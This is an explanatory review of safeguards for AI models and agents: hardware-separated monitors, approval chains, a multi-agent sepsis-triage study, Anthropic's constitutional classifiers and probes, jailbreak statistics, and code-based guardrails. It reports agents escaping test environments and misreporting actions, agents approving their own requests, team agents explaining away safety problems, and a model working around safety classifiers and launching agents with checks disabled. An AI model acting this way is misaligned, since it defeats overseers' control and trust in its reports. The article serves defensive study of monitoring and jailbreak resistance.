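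A prototype of the policy engine made decisions in under ten microseconds, and its rule for passing on permissions held in every trial. Tallam has not yet tested the full architecture on a live agent benchmark. The threat model assumes that no attacker controls the reasoning plane.

### Monitoring from separate hardware

One way to protect the gate is to run it on a different processor. NVIDIA (2026) announced a platform that does this in September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported their actions.

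The platform has two layers, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox on the main processor and keeps policy enforcement separate from the agent's work. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. According to a later post by NVIDIA (2026), BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the language model. Sentry can therefore inspect every exchange and enforce access rules even if an attacker has taken over the machine. It also examines the memory of the agent's environment, so it doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself.

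This gives the monitor separate execution as well as separate code, which Zou and colleagues find missing from other tools. Cutting the path to the model also stops the agent from making new decisions, but a script it has already started can keep running, so the sandbox still has to limit what that script can do. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain threats within milliseconds, but a fast monitor can still misjudge which messages are harmful.

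### When the approvers are models

Rule-based gates can check a file's location against a list, but they can't judge whether a reply to a customer is misleading. Designers may therefore use a second language model as the approver, but this weakens the separation of duties.

Agents might end up approving their own requests. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, separation of duties works for people "because a human cannot approve their own request", but agents can route approvals through one another. Suppose a purchasing agent needs approval from a finance agent, which delegates the check to whichever agent is free. If that is the purchasing agent, the log will show an approval from finance even though only the purchasing agent has looked at the purchase. Tallam's record of the whole chain would let a rule-based gate reject any approval whose chain includes the proposer. That rule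 wouldn't help if the approver were a separate copy of the same model and missed the same problems. Jing's experiments don't cover agents that collude.

Agents can also fail without colluding, because each leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. In each programming team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. Nobody attacked the team, and all its members had the same goals.

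One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of at least

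(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A $1,000 budget pays for treating only 14 patients, or half of the sepsis cases. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

Teams put much less weight on safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of a team on a different task.

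Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder was responsible for one part of the program, so agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole program endangered patients. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that left no agent responsible for the finished program.

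Adding approvers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, peer review among coders, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, none of these was effective, and neither was telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

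The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back within the range of single agents, even in their worst runs. The safety lead alone worked for three of the five models, and the specification alone had a modest and inconsistent effect.

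These results come from one company's models, and two of the four researchers work there. The measure of success was also how a single agent behaves, which may not be the right choice for patients. Even so, the failure of review is a warning to anyone planning to make agents safe by giving each one a reviewer.

The safety lead has authority over every agent's work, but this is compatible with the separation of duties if that authority covers only what the team proposes. A rule-based gate can still check the lead's changes, and an executor with its own permissions can still be the only component that carries them out.

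## How does this compare with monitoring and filtering a deployed model?

A gate that checks typed actions can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, because the harm is in the answer itself and there is no tool call to block. Companies that offer general-purpose models therefore put filters around them. Most are classifiers, trained programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold.

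### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic has published the most detail about such a system, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains its Claude models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a subject. A jailbreak that works only once is much less useful for building a weapon, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers at many stages.

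They built the filter in four steps:

1. People write a constitution, a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreaks.
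4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, along with harmless text from contractors.

One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The constitution specifies what the classifiers are meant to block, but nobody can prove that they block it. Its rules determine only the classifiers' training examples, whereas the rules in GRACE directly determine what is permitted.

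Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although some obtained harmful information. That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical one, which raised refusals on Anthropic's traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These modest increases were therefore measured on a different classifier from the one attacked for 3,000 hours. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and a bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak.

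### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a few

The first design used separate classifiers for questions and answers, so an answer could pass if it seemed harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges to check closely.

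They used a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The probe turns this list, a, into an estimated probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

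Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge exchanges that are unfinished. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

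The finished system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on a small Claude model reads the exchange too.
3. The system combines the two scores, taken before σ converts them, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges it receives. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1% for traffic to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.0.

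Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

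The system in the first row uses the 2025 architecture, yet it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems to come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or a different threshold. The reduction in compute comes partly from the new design and partly from newer models and more efficient software. In the version with two classifiers in sequence, updating the larger classifier alone cut compute to about a third.

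Designers of physical safety systems usually forbid a monitor from depending on the system it guards, as the probe does. But on recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less similar to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. Separate classifiers that learn from the same examples can evidently miss more of the same attacks than a classifier and a probe inside the guarded model.

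### What the rates establish

The 0.05% figure is good evidence about refusals, at least for that month and that model's users. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. The figure counts everything the system flagged, including any harmful requests, so the rate of false alarms can be no higher.

There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. If the two were equally robust, we would expect about three in the smaller sample, and would see one or none about 15% of the time. The final system may well be harder to break, but these results aren't enough to establish that. It does cost far less, with no visible loss of protection.

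A jailbreak rate also depends on who is attacking, while the Simplex guarantee doesn't depend on who sends the commands. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission on each of eight questions, against each of three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had run for weeks or months. Figures from human testers therefore overstate how well a filter would withstand someone with such a tool.

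### Setting the threshold

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing the harm a filter misses means accepting less useful answers, more false alarms or more delay. This is true of a given classifier, since lowering its threshold flags more harmless content along with the harmful. But the argument is too pessimistic about progress, because better classifiers can ease the trade-off, though they don't remove it. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers cut both costs and refusals without an apparent loss of robustness.

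Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberate "safety margin", which blocks many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon researchers then found a way around the filter for cyberattacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

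Two months later it loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was unusable for professional biology research. A later release keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, offered to the public as Fable with strong filters and to organizations that apply for access as Mythos.

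When Fable 5's filter fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's launch estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions. The arrangement looks like Simplex, with Fable 5 as the mission controller, the filter as the monitor and the weaker model as the safety controller. It works to some extent, since Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its filters on performs about as well as the weaker model on cybersecurity tests. Unlike a Simplex safety controller, however, the weaker model is not proven to keep the system safe, only less capable of doing harm.

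Users also need to know when the substitution happens so they can judge the answer and report false alarms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced language models, then apologized and made them visible.

### Filters at other companies, and a model that checks itself

OpenAI also screens in two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. Its first stage checks only whether the text is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a classifier that uses more computation then examines the text flagged as sensitive. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt from the start. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's Moderation API are filtering services for other developers. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a competing vendor, point out that customers get a risk score from these services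 but little insight into how the filter reaches it. Language models used as judges can explain their verdicts, but typically take five to ten times as long as a classifier.

A model can also assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response and rates whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is with another classifier, so neither percentage measures how much real harm the system catches.

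A 1% false alarm rate would be 20 times too high for a filter that aims to refuse 0.05% of traffic. It is more tolerable for self-assessment, which happens after the model has answered and helps people decide what to review. Self-assessment is the least separate monitor in this comparison, and whatever misled the model during the conversation might mislead it again when it assesses that conversation. Zhang and colleagues use it as an additional layer and report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

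### Can anyone prove that a filter works?

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for proofs instead of attack statistics. They trained three filters for toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody can list every toxic sentence, so they worked with x, the list of numbers that each filter computes just before its final step. The final step turns x into the score σ(w·x + b), much as Anthropic's probe does.

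They ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each filter and drew a box around the resulting points. If the box extends from lᵢ to uᵢ in each dimension i, the lowest value before σ is

z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If even the lowest value of w·x + b in the box gives a score above the threshold, the filter catches everything in the box. Suppose a filter has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If x₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 4, the lowest value is 2 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4. If x₂ never exceeded 1, the lowest score would be 0.73 and the proof would succeed.

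All three filters had a gap in every box, even when the researchers used several small boxes instead of a large one. They also fitted probability distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would catch. At the thresholds that best balanced misses and false alarms, GPT-2 would catch 90%, Llama 80% and BERT 55%. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but also raised its false alarms on 100 harmless test prompts from 6 to 59.

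These results are mathematically sound, but a gap is a point in the box that may not correspond to any text. In the two-number example, perhaps no toxic prompt combines x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 4. Kezins and colleagues can't convert such a point back into words. They did find toxic prompts among the original 10,000 that scored as low as 0.002. These are genuine misses, but ordinary testing would have found them too, and a single miss inside a box is enough to make its proof fail.

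The boxes also describe toxicity poorly. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held back, so even a successful proof would have covered little. The method checks only the final step of each filter and covers only toxicity. It has not been applied to Anthropic's classifiers, so it is not evidence of a gap in them. It does show that a filter can perform well on tests and still be far from proven, since the Llama filter was 98.5% accurate on the test prompts.

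### How much can ordinary rules enforce?

Developers can prove more about the safety of agents that act through tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examines "symbolic guardrails", which are checks written in ordinary program code. The study first reviews 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. Of these, 61% give the agent no safety rules, and 24% give only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks set requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

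The researchers then analysed an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records agent in detail. The benchmarks for the first two came with written rules, but the medical records benchmark did not. The researchers had language models write rules for it, which makes that case less realistic.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
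| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). For example, the tool that cancels airline tickets can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight hasn't left. Other checks fix the format of a request, ask the user to confirm it or show a prewritten message. The other five requirements, all for the medical agent, needed rules about the order of steps or the kind of information tracking that CaMeL uses.

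Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without these checks. In both cases, the agent's prompt contained the full rules:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

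With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks can block. More surprisingly, success didn't fall. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically clear, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance. Some of the medical gain may reflect the choice of comparison, because an agent with more general tools and no checks succeeded on 64% of tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a permitted alternative, whereas an unchecked agent would have finished with the wrong result.

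Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and probably break fewer rules. The case for the checks doesn't depend on exactly how often a model breaks rules, because a line of code that blocks the cancellation of a flight that has already been flown works equally well with any model.

### The other 26%

The 33 requirements that the researchers could not enforce fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as remaining neutral with a patient. Some forbid the agent from making things up. Others prescribe a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the trip details. The rest depend on common sense.

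Developers can sometimes redesign the agent so that a rule becomes enforceable. They could split the booking conversation between two agents, so that the one that discusses the trip starts only after the other has recorded the customer's details. They can also replace a vague rule with a precise one. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably recognize an explicit request, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". The drawback is that the tool stays blocked if a customer asks in other words, such as "I want something for my trouble".

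The number of requirements is also a poor measure of how much harm they prevent. An agent that invents a patient's allergy history may do more damage than one that breaks ten formatting rules, and code can't detect the error unless it has the right record to compare. The practical option for such cases is a language-model judge or a trained filter, but someone has to measure its error rate.

For a general-purpose assistant, the share of rules that can't be enforced is probably much larger. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that apply across tasks, because their tasks and tools are too varied to list in advance.

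### The approaches side by side

| | Physical safety monitor (Simplex) | Rules on an agent's actions | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the safety controller can still recover from the next state | The tool, arguments and permissions in a request | Prompts, answers or the model's activations |
| Kind of assurance | Proof under stated operating assumptions | Guarantee that listed rules hold, if every action passes the check | Measured rate on past traffic and known attacks |
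| Open-ended harms | Only the hazards in the specification | Few | Many, though less reliably outside its training examples |
| False alarms | More with cautious limits or poor sensors | Rare if the rule is exact, common if it is a crude substitute | 0.036% to 0.38% of traffic refused across Anthropic's designs, far more with a wide safety margin |
| Cost | Modelling, proof and a second controller | Engineering work for each tool, little computing | Training and testing, plus about 1% to 24% more computing for Anthropic's two generations |
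| Ease of change | New analysis if the machine changes | Edit the rule and test it | Rewrite the constitution, retrain and test again |
| Written specification | Essential, in mathematical form | Essential, in exact terms | Plain-English categories, which examples fill in |

### The case for filters

The best argument for filters is that they can make distinctions that explicit rules can't. A rule can use a robot's stopping distance or the amount of a refund, but no formula separates a chemistry lesson from help with a weapon. A rule that forbids particular words would block textbooks and miss paraphrases. A classifier learns the boundary from examples, so it can recognize a dangerous request in another language or in words nobody listed.

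Filters also suit harms that build up over many answers. Suppose a jailbreak gets each answer through 30% of the time, and building a weapon requires ten answers. The attacker needs about 33 attempts on average, and each of the roughly 23 that fail is a chance to detect the attacker. A safeguards report by Anthropic describes classifiers that act in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Detecting a failure afterwards can't undo the injury when a robot hits a person, so an error rate that is acceptable for a chatbot may be unacceptable for a robot's brake.

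A company can retrain a filter without retraining the model it guards. It can also let outsiders test the filter before release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic did this with US and UK government institutes.

A filter might catch a harmful action that none of the 42 airline rules covers, though this isn't guaranteed. Code that only enforces those rules would let the action through.

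These arguments are weaker when one mistake is irreversible, when attackers can retry without being noticed, or when a developer could write the rule down. For example, a classifier would be a poor way to check whether a flight has already left, however accurate it was.

### A filter inside a modular design

A filter is a separate component with its own code and the authority to block the model, although a probe shares the model's execution. A filter therefore needs complete mediation as much as any other monitor does. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

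Capable agents may find such openings on their own. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Since a better classifier wouldn't prevent this, the filter and the permission checks should sit where the agent can't switch them off, behind a partition and with separate credentials like those in the separation-of-duties designs.

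An airline agent could combine the approaches like this:

1. Code checks each proposed refund against the ticket, the customer and the amount.
2. A filter reads the agent's message for invented promises or abusive language.
3. A small rule-based program releases the refund and the message only if both checks pass, and treats a late or missing verdict as a refusal.

The filter can block a refund but can't approve one that the code rejects, so an attacker who fools the filter still can't get a refund that breaks the rules. Engineers could verify the code in the first and third steps and measure the filter's error rate separately.

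The drawback is more false alarms, which add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of steps, and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 steps has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. This is another reason to refuse only the flagged step, as Arbiter-K does, instead of ending the session.
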